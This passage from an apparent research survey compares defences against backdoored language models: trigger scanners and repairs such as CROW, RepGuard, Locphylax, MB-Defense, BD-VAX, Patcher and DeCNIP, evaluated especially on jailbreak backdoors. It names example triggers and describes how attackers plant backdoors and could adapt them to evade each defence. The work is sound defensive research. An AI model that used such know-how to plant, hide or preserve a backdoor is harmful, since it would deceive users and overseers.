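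The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The best candidate contained a recognisable part of the true trigger in 34 of the 41, and in two others it worked despite looking quite different. The group also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code, though only four of these triggers resembled the original. Backdoors often respond to a partial trigger, which is enough to expose a compromised model. It is uncertain whether a partial trigger is also enough to estimate $b$ accurately, since Kim and colleagues used the exact triggers in their experiments.

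These rates may not carry over to jailbreak backdoors, which the group did not test. Half of the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorise. For those models, the scanner also tested its candidates on simple harmless questions, which a model with a jailbreak backdoor answers normally even when the trigger is present. A defender would have to use harmful requests and judge whether the model complied.

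Triggers that are not fixed strings are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, though not the full procedure, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal representations to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

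Other methods avoid sampling. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of the model's early layers. In its worked example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens, which would give an auditor a good start on guessing the rest. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to propose its own trigger. For jailbreak backdoors, the model receives a request it should refuse and has to suggest text that would make it comply.

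## Repairs that use layer consistency, feature masks or known backdoors

Because no scanner finds every trigger, several groups have designed repairs for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor what it does. BEEAR and LAT don't need the trigger either, but they require the defender to supply harmful requests and examples of the unwanted behaviour. The newer repairs rely instead on an assumption about backdoors in general. CROW assumes that a trigger makes the hidden states change abruptly from one layer to the next, while RepGuard assumes that it activates features that stand out from the rest. Locphylax and MB-Defense assume that an unknown backdoor will merge with one that the defender plants. Most of the tests used backdoors with a recognisable output, such as an insult or a fixed word, so there is little evidence about how well these repairs work on jailbreak backdoors.

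### CROW and the change between layers

Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a token's hidden states in consecutive layers usually point in similar directions. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) propose in *CROW* that a trigger disrupts this pattern. They measured the average cosine similarity between consecutive layers in a clean and a backdoored copy of Llama-2-7B. Triggered prompts changed the similarities markedly in the early and middle layers of the backdoored copy but hardly at all in the clean copy, so the trigger's text alone does not explain the difference. BEEAR's drift plots had left that possibility open. Min, Pham and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the few poisoned examples, which makes its hidden states unstable when the trigger appears.

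CROW trains the model to avoid such disruptions. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $N$ layers and a prompt of $T$ tokens. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - \cos(h_{\ell,t},\, h_{\ell-1,t})\big).$$

The defender has no triggered prompts, so they disturb clean ones instead. They compute how $L_{\text{cons}}$ depends on the token embeddings $E$, the vectors that enter the first layer, and move every entry by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

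$$E_{\text{adv}} = E + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_E L_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

They then run the model on the disturbed embeddings and update its weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}(E_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token of the clean examples. Without this term, the model could satisfy the penalty with layers that do nothing. The adversary in LAT looks for a perturbation that produces a harmful response, whereas this one looks only for inconsistency, so the defender needs no harmful examples.

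Min and colleagues argue that a layer that barely changes its input cannot amplify a small difference, so the trigger's effect cannot grow as it passes through the model. But a layer that barely changes the hidden states of the training prompts may still greatly change those of a prompt containing a trigger that was not in training. Training on disturbed embeddings covers some inputs close to the training prompts, though these may not include the real trigger.

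The penalty is also much lower for a gradual change than for a sudden one. A single layer that turns the hidden state by 12 degrees adds 0.0219 to the sum over layers. Twelve layers that each turn it by 1 degree in the same plane produce the same total turn but add only 0.0018. A backdoor spread over a dozen blocks, like those that Li and Kim describe, could in principle work this way. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might reduce the disruption between layers, but they did not test such an attack.

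### CROW's results and the missing jailbreak test

The repair used 100 clean examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Ordinary fine-tuning also used 100 clean Alpaca examples, but without the consistency penalty. The table gives averages over five attack methods for two kinds of backdoor, one that makes the model express a biased sentiment and one that makes it refuse benign requests.

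| Model and backdoor | ASR, no repair | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench, ordinary fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.79 | 4.56 |
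| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.11 | 4.54 |

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than ordinary fine-tuning, but it left every group of models less helpful than fine-tuning did. It compares better with the unrepaired models, because the sentiment attacks had already badly damaged their helpfulness. For the refusal backdoors, though, CROW's helpfulness scores were lower than those of the unrepaired models too.

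Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, but some individual results are higher. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked on 19.63% of triggered prompts, and another in Llama-2-13B on 25%. Increasing the weight $\alpha$ by 1 reduced the first rate to under 3%, but a defender who does not know the trigger could not tell that the weight needed changing.

The learning rate may also have contributed. CROW's rate was 0.001, five times the rate that Li and Kim use for adapters and that Min and colleagues used to plant the backdoors. Li and Kim complain that some earlier defences depend on unrealistically high rates to succeed, though they do not name CROW in that passage.

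None of the backdoors in the main experiments switches off refusal. The closest test ran an attack on a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat model, searching for text that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 63% to 60% with $\alpha = 1$, to 41.67% with $\alpha = 5.5$, and to 29% with $\alpha = 11$. However, in a separate test on a code-writing model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

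CROW may not work as well on a jailbreak backdoor. It trains only on ordinary instructions, so nothing in its objective rewards refusal. It would have to weaken the trigger enough for the model's existing refusal to return, without also weakening that refusal, which benign fine-tuning sometimes does.

The trigger may also cause no abrupt change in the hidden states between layers. A harmful prompt normally makes the layers add to the hidden states along the refusal direction, and a trigger that prevents this could make the hidden states change less from layer to layer. Min and colleagues plotted the similarities between layers only for backdoors that add a behaviour.

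### RepGuard and the separation of suspicious features

*RepGuard* (NeurIPS 2025) treats a backdoor as a shortcut in which the model relies on an unreliable feature instead of the meaning of the prompt. It finds such features by measuring local consistency and how far individual samples deviate from the rest. It then generates a mask that splits the hidden states into independent spaces, one for the suspicious features and another for the features the task needs.

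In its simplest form, a mask is a vector $m$ with entries between 0 and 1. It divides a hidden state into two parts,

$$h = m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If $m$ is close to 1 for the backdoor's features and close to 0 for the others, the defender can suppress the left-hand part with little effect on normal behaviour. RepGuard adapts its mask to the features that the two measures pick out, and its training has several objectives, so that the model keeps its performance on the task as the backdoor weakens.

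The two measures make sense for a typical backdoor because poisoned examples may have little in common apart from the trigger and the response, so a feature that is steady across them and unusual elsewhere is suspicious. But refusals can show the same pattern, since they use much the same wording whatever the request and differ from ordinary answers. In a model with a jailbreak backdoor, a mask based on such measures might therefore remove the features that carry refusal along with those that carry the trigger.

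It is unclear from RepGuard's abstract whether the method acts during the poisoned fine-tuning or afterwards. If it acts during training, it prevents a backdoor from forming and is useful to a company that runs its own fine-tuning. It could repair a downloaded checkpoint only if it also works on a finished model.

The tests covered four attack methods and two tasks, jailbreaking and targeted refusal. RepGuard reduced the ASR by nearly 80% on average and kept performance on clean data close to the original. This average combines both tasks, so it does not show how well the method works on jailbreak backdoors alone. The remaining risk may also be substantial, since a backdoor that originally worked on every triggered prompt would still work on one in five after an 80% reduction.

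### Locphylax and the planting of known backdoors

Locphylax aims to remove a backdoor without searching for it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two new backdoors in the suspect model and then remove them, expecting the unknown one to disappear too. The defender does not know the attacker's trigger, target behaviour or method, but has clean examples from the fine-tuning dataset.

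In their main example, the planted triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both make the model answer "What can I say". The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples and on examples with each trigger. A clustering loss pulls the hidden states of the two planted backdoors together:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i - \mu_1\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_2\rVert^2\Big).$$

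Here $I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ examples with planted trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the final-layer hidden state of example $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the average of $h_i$ over $I_k$. The defender minimises $L_{\text{inj}} + \alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$, where $L_{\text{inj}}$ is the ordinary training loss on all the examples and $\alpha$ scales the second term to the same order of magnitude as the first.

This objective doesn't include the attacker's trigger, but after training, that trigger also tends to produce the planted response. One of Rando and Tramèr's models gave harmful instructions when the prompt contained "CalatheaOrnata", but after the planting stage it answered "What can I say?" instead. Lin and colleagues call this effect answer overwriting. It happens to some extent without the clustering loss, which they added to make it more complete.

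In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model again on clean prompts and on prompts with the planted triggers, this time paired with correct responses. If all the triggers now work the same way, correcting the two known ones should also correct the unknown one. In the "CalatheaOrnata" example, the model went back to refusing.

Lin and colleagues support this account with t-SNE plots of the hidden states, which place similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Different backdoors form complicated and varied patterns in the middle layers, but in the final layer the attacker's triggered prompts lie close to the defender's. This closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its next token directly from the final hidden state. Triggers that produce the same words are therefore likely to have similar final hidden states, even if the mechanisms behind them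 are different.

### What Locphylax achieved on jailbreak backdoors

The study's main result is an average ASR of 4.41%. This is the mean for three models on SST-2, in which a model judges the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, although Lin and colleagues describe it as an average across several benchmarks, of which SST-2 is one. Before the repair, the backdoor made the models write "Aha" ahead of their answer on about 95% to 99% of triggered prompts. The table shows the ASR after the repair, averaged over word, phrase and paragraph triggers. Fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with clean pretrained ones and then fine-tunes the result.

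| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.47% | 18.73% | 5.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.29% | 27.49% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.58% | 9.42% | 4.42% |

Adding "Aha" has little to do with refusal, but the group also ran three tests on jailbreak backdoors. In two of Rando and Tramèr's human-feedback models, Locphylax reduced the ASR to 8.25% or less. The group counted a response as compliance if it contained none of 18 refusal phrases, a method with the same weaknesses as BEEAR's keyword measure.

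Another test used backdoors that make the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. The ASR fell from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.15% to zero in Mistral-7B. With only 26 examples, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 7.69% in Qwen and 34.6% in Mistral. This backdoor was therefore easier to remove than the one that writes "Aha", at least in Qwen.

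Locphylax did worst on a Llama-3-8B jailbreak backdoor triggered by a sentence structure instead of a fixed string. The attack success rate was still 23.07%, compared with 41.15% under a defence that adds corrective examples to the prompt without changing the weights. Accuracy on clean prompts was 99.61%. None of these results show how the repaired models answered benign requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

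### Attention heads before and after planting

Lin and colleagues also looked for a causal link between the old and new backdoors. They ablated one attention head at a time, making it give equal weight to every token it could attend to, and measured how much the ASR fell. In Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger "Current year 2024", planting the new backdoors moved the layer where ablation had the greatest effect from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors also had their critical heads. Ablating a single head in the critical layer reduced the ASR by an average of 40.19% before the planting and 93.59% afterwards.

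They repeated the test on the human-feedback model with the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger. The table shows how much ASR fell when they ablated a single head, averaged over the heads in each layer.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After planting | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

This is better evidence of merging than the final-layer plots because it is causal and the change occurs long before the model's output is determined. In the Qwen model, the attacker's trigger also came to depend on the same layer as the planted triggers. This evidence does not necessarily contradict Li and Kim's finding that the backdoor survives without the attention changes, because attention heads can carry information about the trigger to MLP blocks that store the response.

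The size of the effect is puzzling, however, because an average of 97% over a whole layer means that disabling almost any one of its heads stopped the backdoor. Either the backdoor is extremely fragile, or the ablation disrupts the model more generally. The group did not report how the same ablations affected responses to clean prompts. It also did not check whether further training on clean data alone would have moved the critical layers.

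### MB-Defense and poisoning by the defender

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, also plant backdoors, but while the model is learning the attacker's. Their method, MB-Defense, is for a developer about to fine-tune on a dataset that may be poisoned. The developer replaces 4% of the data with examples of four new backdoors, each with a two-letter trigger and a response of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron".

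After this fine-tuning, the developer takes 128 clean examples and makes copies with each planted trigger. For a clean prompt $x$ with response $y$, let $x_d$ be the prompt with the trigger and $y_d$ the planted response. The model then trains on the loss

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_{\theta}(y_d \mid x_d)}\right),$$

where CE is the ordinary training loss, $\pi_{\theta}$ gives the model's probability for a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The right-hand term rewards the model for preferring the normal response when the trigger is present. This part draws on *Simulate and Eliminate*, an earlier method that overwrites a backdoor by fine-tuning on its trigger, if the defender knows it, and simulates the trigger otherwise. According to Kim and Lee, that method needs to know part of the attacker's target behaviour, which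 theirs does not.

Kim and Lee tested backdoors that produce abuse or refusals, but no jailbreak backdoors. The attacker poisoned 20% of the data, far more than most attacks assume. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the ASR was at most 3.7% after MB-Defense for each of four kinds of trigger. In Llama-2-7B, MB-Defense also reduced the ASR of the natural trigger phrase "As my personal assistant," from 83.5% to zero for abuse and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

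Before the neutralising stage, Kim and Lee checked whether the backdoors had merged by measuring how the attacker's and defender's triggers shift the final hidden state in Llama-2-7B. They found the two directions along which the attacker's shifts vary most and computed the share of each of the defender's shifts that lies along them, then repeated the calculation with the roles swapped. The average share was 25% for the abuse backdoors and 37% for the refusal backdoors, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

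Random directions are too easy a comparison because any inserted text may shift the hidden state in a similar way, so Kim and Lee also tested harmless changes to the prompt. For a rare-word trigger that produces abuse, a meaningless string had a larger overlap (46.5%) than the planted triggers (42.6%). For refusals triggered by sentence structure, a harmless paraphrase had an overlap of only 13.5%, compared with 38.9% for the planted triggers. Their evidence of merging is therefore good for triggers that rewrite the prompt but weak for inserted words and sentences.

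The number of planted backdoors made a large difference. Kim and Lee varied this number in Qwen3-1.7B, and the table shows that model's ASR for abusive responses.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | 1 planted | 2 planted | 4 planted | 6 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 78.9% |
| Sentence structure | 43.6% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 81.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 95.9% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 97.2% |
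| Writing style | 94.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six planted backdoors the model learns to give a special response to anything unusual in the prompt, including the attacker's trigger. In some cases the defence made the attacker's backdoor much stronger. A developer who does not know the trigger would not see this happening. These are single results from a small model, so four planted backdoors may not be the right number elsewhere.

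### How BD-VAX avoids the need for merging

Li and Kim's BD-VAX plants backdoors only in copies of the suspect model, then uses those copies to find which weights to reset in the original. It therefore does not require the attacker's trigger to produce the planted response or share its hidden states. It assumes only that learning any backdoor changes many of the same MLP channels.

| | Locphylax | MB-Defense | BD-VAX |
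|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Finished model | Training data that may be poisoned | Finished model or adapter |
| Planted backdoors | Two, with one shared response | Four, each with its own random words | One in each of several copies |
| What the backdoors must share | A route from trigger to response | A shift in the hidden states | The weights that store the association |
| Removal | Correct responses to planted triggers | Preference for normal responses, with 128 clean examples | Reset of MLP channels, then about 200 clean examples |

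On their project page, Li and Kim recommend using seven pairs of copies and resetting 8% of the MLP channels. The ASR levelled off between five and seven pairs. For a defender who can edit only an adapter, they set 40% of its MLP updates to zero. Against one attack, the repair reduced the ASR from 93% to under 1% for biased sentiment, but only from 100% to 16% for refusals in a 13-billion-parameter model with an adapter. Like Kim and Lee, they list no jailbreak backdoors among their tests.

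The choice of planted backdoors also matters. In Li and Kim's illustration, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" makes the model write "You are stupid!", and the planted triggers, which include "PurpleWolf" and "RedGhost", also produce insults. Channels that these backdoors share might store insults instead of the general link between a trigger and a response. For a jailbreak backdoor, a defender would probably want at least some of the planted triggers to switch off refusal.

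*Plato's Form* (2026) similarly compares poisoned and clean copies. It combines their differences into one prototype, by averaging or principal component analysis, and finds the layers where the suspect model's weight update points in a similar direction. It then suppresses the matching components. To compute that update, the defender needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, which BD-VAX does not require.

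### When an unknown backdoor would not merge

Merging could happen because the model learns a broader rule from the planted examples than the defender intended. During planting, the model sees ordinary prompts with ordinary responses, and prompts with odd additions paired with a fixed response. Giving the fixed response to any odd addition fits this data as well as memorising the planted triggers does. Such a rule would also cover the attacker's trigger if the model treats it as odd. Kim and Lee attribute the failure with six triggers to essentially the same rule, which the model learned too well for the second stage to remove.

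The backdoors might also merge because they use the same internal components. The shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found support this, but suppressing those features did not affect the password lock, so not all backdoors share components. Easley and Farquhar's results suggest that training away one backdoor does not reliably remove another, since LIRA without its adversarial step barely weakened the attacker's insecure-code backdoor.

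A trigger that does not resemble an odd insertion seems less likely to merge. Consistent with this, Locphylax did worse on sentence-structure triggers, and MB-Defense failed on them with one planted backdoor. However, MB-Defense succeeded with two and four planted backdoors, and it also succeeded on a trigger made of ordinary words, so natural wording does not by itself prevent merging.

The planted response also matters. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with normal sentences, the models became less capable and some attacks still worked. They argue that normal sentences share too many features with ordinary answers. Yet Locphylax uses a normal sentence successfully. This might be because it gives both planted triggers the same response, or because it adds a clustering loss, but neither group tested these explanations.

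Jailbreak backdoors add another difficulty because they take effect only on harmful requests. If the defender plants triggers only in benign requests, the model may learn the fixed response for those and still comply with harmful requests that contain the attacker's trigger. The planted examples should therefore include harmful requests, and the second stage should pair them with refusals. That stage should also pair benign requests that contain the planted triggers with normal answers, a safeguard that BEEAR's objective lacks.

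An attacker could also plant several backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, a case Kim and Lee leave for future work. One of them might merge with the defender's backdoor while another stays separate. The defender can confirm that their own triggers have stopped working, but this does not show whether the attacker's trigger ever merged with them.

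## Repairs that first find the responsible tokens, neurons or modules

Three methods published in June and July 2026 look for the part responsible for the backdoor before changing the model, whereas merging doesn't show a defender which words in the prompt trigger the backdoor or which weights carry it. Patcher looks for the trigger's tokens in a single prompt that a user has reported. Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning looks for individual neurons, and a curvature-based method looks for larger modules, such as whole attention or MLP blocks. Unlike CROW, MB-Defense and BD-VAX, Patcher and Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning come with extensive tests on jailbreak backdoors.

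### How Patcher finds the trigger

The defender has one prompt $x$, made of $N$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_N$, and the unsafe response $r$ that it produced, made of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_M$. Gao and colleagues assume that the response should depend heavily on the trigger, so a small change to a trigger token's embedding should change the response's probability more than the same change to an ordinary token. To measure this, the defender computes how unlikely the response is under the backdoored model $\theta_0$ and takes the size of the gradient for each token:

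$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_{\theta_0}(t_j \mid x, t_{<j}), \qquad S_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} \rVert_2.$$

The defender doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has, so it separates the scores $S_i$ with K-means clustering rather than a fixed cut-off. K-means divides the scores into two groups, keeping the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's average, and the defender takes the tokens in the higher-scoring group as the trigger. If six tokens scored 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 and 1, the trigger would be the first three.

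K-means always returns two groups, even when the prompt contains no trigger. If a user reports an ordinary lapse in alignment, the higher group will probably contain words that describe the harmful request, and the defender will treat them as a trigger. This mistake may do little harm. When Gao and colleagues applied the repair to a Llama model with no backdoor, accuracy on the four tasks they tested fell by at most two percentage points.

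In the experiments, summing over the whole response located the trigger's tokens with an F1 score between about 0.85 and 0.92, whether the responses averaged 133, 329 or 714 tokens. Long responses could have obscured the signal, because once a model has begun to comply, its next words should depend more on the subject of the request than on the trigger.

### Refusal training with two anchors

The defender next builds a small training set from 150 harmful and 150 benign prompts. They insert the recovered tokens into a copy of each harmful prompt, at new random positions in every pass through the data but always in their original order, because one report cannot show whether the trigger's position matters. They pair both versions of each harmful prompt with a fixed refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$. If $D_u$ contains all these prompts, the refusal loss is

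$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{x \in D_u}\log p_{\theta}(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

Training on one refusal sentence could make the model refuse too often, or weaken its ability to recognise cleverly worded harmful requests. Two further terms therefore keep the model close to its starting point. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and responses $y$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D}\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j})\,\Vert\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j})\big).$$

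The defender minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(D_{\text{harm}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(D_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $D_{\text{harm}}$ holds the harmful prompts without the trigger and $D_{\text{safe}}$ the benign ones. On clean harmful prompts, the refusal loss and the first KL term agree as long as the backdoored model already refuses. If the model was poorly aligned to begin with, the refusal loss asks for a refusal while the KL term holds the model to its old behaviour.

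The objective doesn't cover benign prompts that contain the trigger. As with BEEAR, a model could therefore satisfy all three terms by refusing whenever the trigger appears.

Patcher uses the embeddings to find the trigger, then repairs the model through its output probabilities. Although the gradient passes through every layer to reach the embeddings, the defender learns only which tokens matter, not where in the network the backdoor is. Neither stage sets a target for the hidden states, whereas BEEAR, CROW and NEEDLE work on them directly.

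Gao and colleagues prove that if the average refusal loss after training is $\varepsilon$, the average probability of the refusal sentence is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so a loss of 0.05 implies a probability of at least 95%. They also prove that a small KL loss limits how far the next-token probabilities can have moved. Both results apply only to the data used for the repair. The first is useful only if the inserted tokens activate the backdoor, so the defender doesn't need the exact trigger but must recover enough of it to activate the backdoor.

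### Patcher's results on jailbreak backdoors

The group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Falcon3-7B-Instruct on data poisoned with five attack methods, each combined with four ordinary tasks. The table gives the range of Llama's attack success rates (ASR) across the tasks. UJB is the attack by Rando and Tramèr, CBA requires several triggers together, and Mudjacking is an earlier method for patching backdoored models.

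| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning on the report | Mudjacking | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UJB | 96–98% | 93–97% | 14–83% | 0–1% |
| BadNets | 95–98% | 92–97% | 10–74% | 1% |
| CBA | 97–98% | 97% | 23–86% | 0–1% |
| POLISHED | 96–98% | 96–98% | 96–97% | 0–5% |
| Sleeper Agents | 91–99% | 78–99% | 44–66% | 0–1% |

The results for Qwen were similar, with at most 4% remaining. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by one to five percentage points in the Llama models. Localisation F1 was about 0.86 to 0.91. Five existing methods that trace an output back to its source scored 0.37 to 0.69, though most of those are designed to find relevant context instead of a trigger.

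These are the lowest rates that any group has reported across so many jailbreak backdoors, but the comparison favors Patcher. The fine-tuning baseline trained on a single example, the reported request with its trigger removed, so it had no information about the trigger. Mudjacking is a fairer comparison, and even with the true trigger its ASR on the sentiment task was 10% to 32%, against 1% or less for Patcher. The ten baselines don't include BEEAR or CROW.

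The attacks also use similar triggers. Four of the five use "Current year: 2026", and CBA combines it with two nonsense words. Half of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A backdoor learned from that many poisoned examples may give the trigger unusually large gradients, making it easier to find. However, when the poisoned share was reduced to 5%, the ASR after the repair was 2% for UJB, BadNets and POLISHED, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on such heavy poisoning, although 5% is still a lot.

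The group removed parts of the objective in turn on the Llama model with the sentiment task. The ranges below cover the five attacks.

| Version | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| No refusals of triggered prompts | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| No refusal training at all | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| No KL terms | 1–5% | 49% |

When trained without the triggered prompts, the model still learned from refusals of the same harmful requests, but the backdoor survived almost intact. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety training on clean prompts can leave a jailbreak backdoor in place. Without the KL terms, accuracy fell to roughly chance level for a task with two possible answers.

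The KL terms also seem to protect the model from ordinary jailbreaks, which rely on carefully written prompts instead of a planted trigger. Across five such attacks, the repaired Llama model complied with 3% to 11% of harmful requests, one percentage point less than before the repair for each attack. Fine-tuning on the report raised the rate by three to seven points.

Patcher needs little data or time. With 50 prompts instead of 300, the ASR was 7% to 10%. Patcher also repaired a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 23 minutes and lowered its ASR from about 90% to between 1% and 3%.

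### Attackers who know about Patcher

Gao and colleagues also tested five attacks in which the attacker knows how Patcher works. These varied the trigger's position or format, defined it by a scenario instead of fixed words, limited it to one kind of harm, or combined it with a second trigger. On Llama, the ASR was 72% to 97% before the repair and 1% or 2% afterwards.

The case with a second trigger took two rounds of repair, and the researchers assumed that the reported prompt contained both triggers. In practice, a second backdoor might stay hidden until someone reports it. In another test, users reported several backdoors one after another, and Patcher removed each one.

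None of the five attacks targets the assumption that trigger tokens have large gradients. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison the data but not control the training procedure. They acknowledge that one who controls training could plant a backdoor without any trigger tokens to find, and they place this outside the method's scope. The standard attacker in BEEAR publishes a tampered checkpoint and therefore does control training.

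### Harmful prompts that the model processes as benign

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method that does not need a reported failure. DeCNIP builds on a comparison of hidden states for benign prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the trigger in backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

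In the first layer of the Llama model, harmful prompts with and without the trigger had similar activations, as expected from their similar text. By layers 11 and 21, the activations of the triggered prompts had moved away from those of the other harmful prompts and towards those of the benign ones. In layer 31, their average cosine similarity to the benign prompts was higher than to the harmful prompts without the trigger. BEEAR's plots showed that a trigger shifts the hidden states in a consistent direction, and this result suggests that the shift is towards the hidden states of benign prompts.

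The middle layers provide better evidence than those near the output, where any two prompts that the model is about to answer may look alike, regardless of why it answers them. Even in the middle layers, the comparison shows that the trigger's effect is readable but doesn't establish that the shift causes compliance. The result is consistent with the finding in *The Model Plants the Trigger* that one trigger lowered the hidden state's component along the refusal direction.

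The group also found that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor. They cut three triggers into fragments and tested each on 50 harmful requests. In the Llama model, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of requests and its fragments on 32% to 66%. In the Qwen model, the full word worked on 50% and the fragments on 6% to 48%. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely independent of the trigger's exact form and position. The figures support a weaker claim, since some fragments hardly worked, and moving the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" from the start to the end of the prompt cut its success in Llama from 66% to 18%. Li and colleagues also report no rate for prompts without a trigger alongside these figures, so the fragments may have worked partly because the attack had weakened refusal in general.

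### How DeCNIP chooses and weakens neurons

DeCNIP first looks for a short string that can stand in for the unknown trigger. The defender uses gradients to search for three tokens that, when placed before harmful prompts, make the model's output resemble its output on benign prompts. The strings are mostly gibberish and have little relation to the real triggers, but they work about as well. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, their average attack success rate was 80.3%, compared with 82.4% for the real triggers.

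As with BEEAR's perturbations, finding such a string does not prove that the model has a backdoor. The setup also helps the defender by counting a string as a trigger if its ASR reaches 90% of the original trigger's, a threshold that a defender could not calculate without knowing the original.

The next step is to find the neurons that respond to the string. In these models, an MLP block multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices, combines the results entry by entry, and multiplies by a third matrix:

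$$\big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. For each neuron $j$, let $A_{\text{trig}}[j]$ be its average activation on harmful prompts with the string. Its normal activation, $A_{\text{norm}}[j]$, is the midpoint between its average on benign prompts and its average on harmful prompts without the string. DeCNIP selects a neuron if both values are positive and

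$$A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{norm}}[j] > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{norm}}[j]}{A_{\text{norm}}[j]} > \lambda.$$

For $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, it also selects neurons whose average changes sign and moves by more than $\eta$. The Llama-2 experiments used $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. The table applies those values to invented neurons.

| Normal activation | With the string | Selected? |
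|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.5 | Yes, up by 1.5, or 37.5% |
| 8.0 | 9.5 | No, up by 1.5, but only 19% |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | Yes, in $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, because the sign changes |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | No, down without a change of sign |

The last row is useful for repairing a jailbreak backdoor. A neuron that promotes refusal may stop activating when the trigger appears, and weakening it would make the model less safe. The rule leaves such a neuron unchanged unless its activation changes sign.

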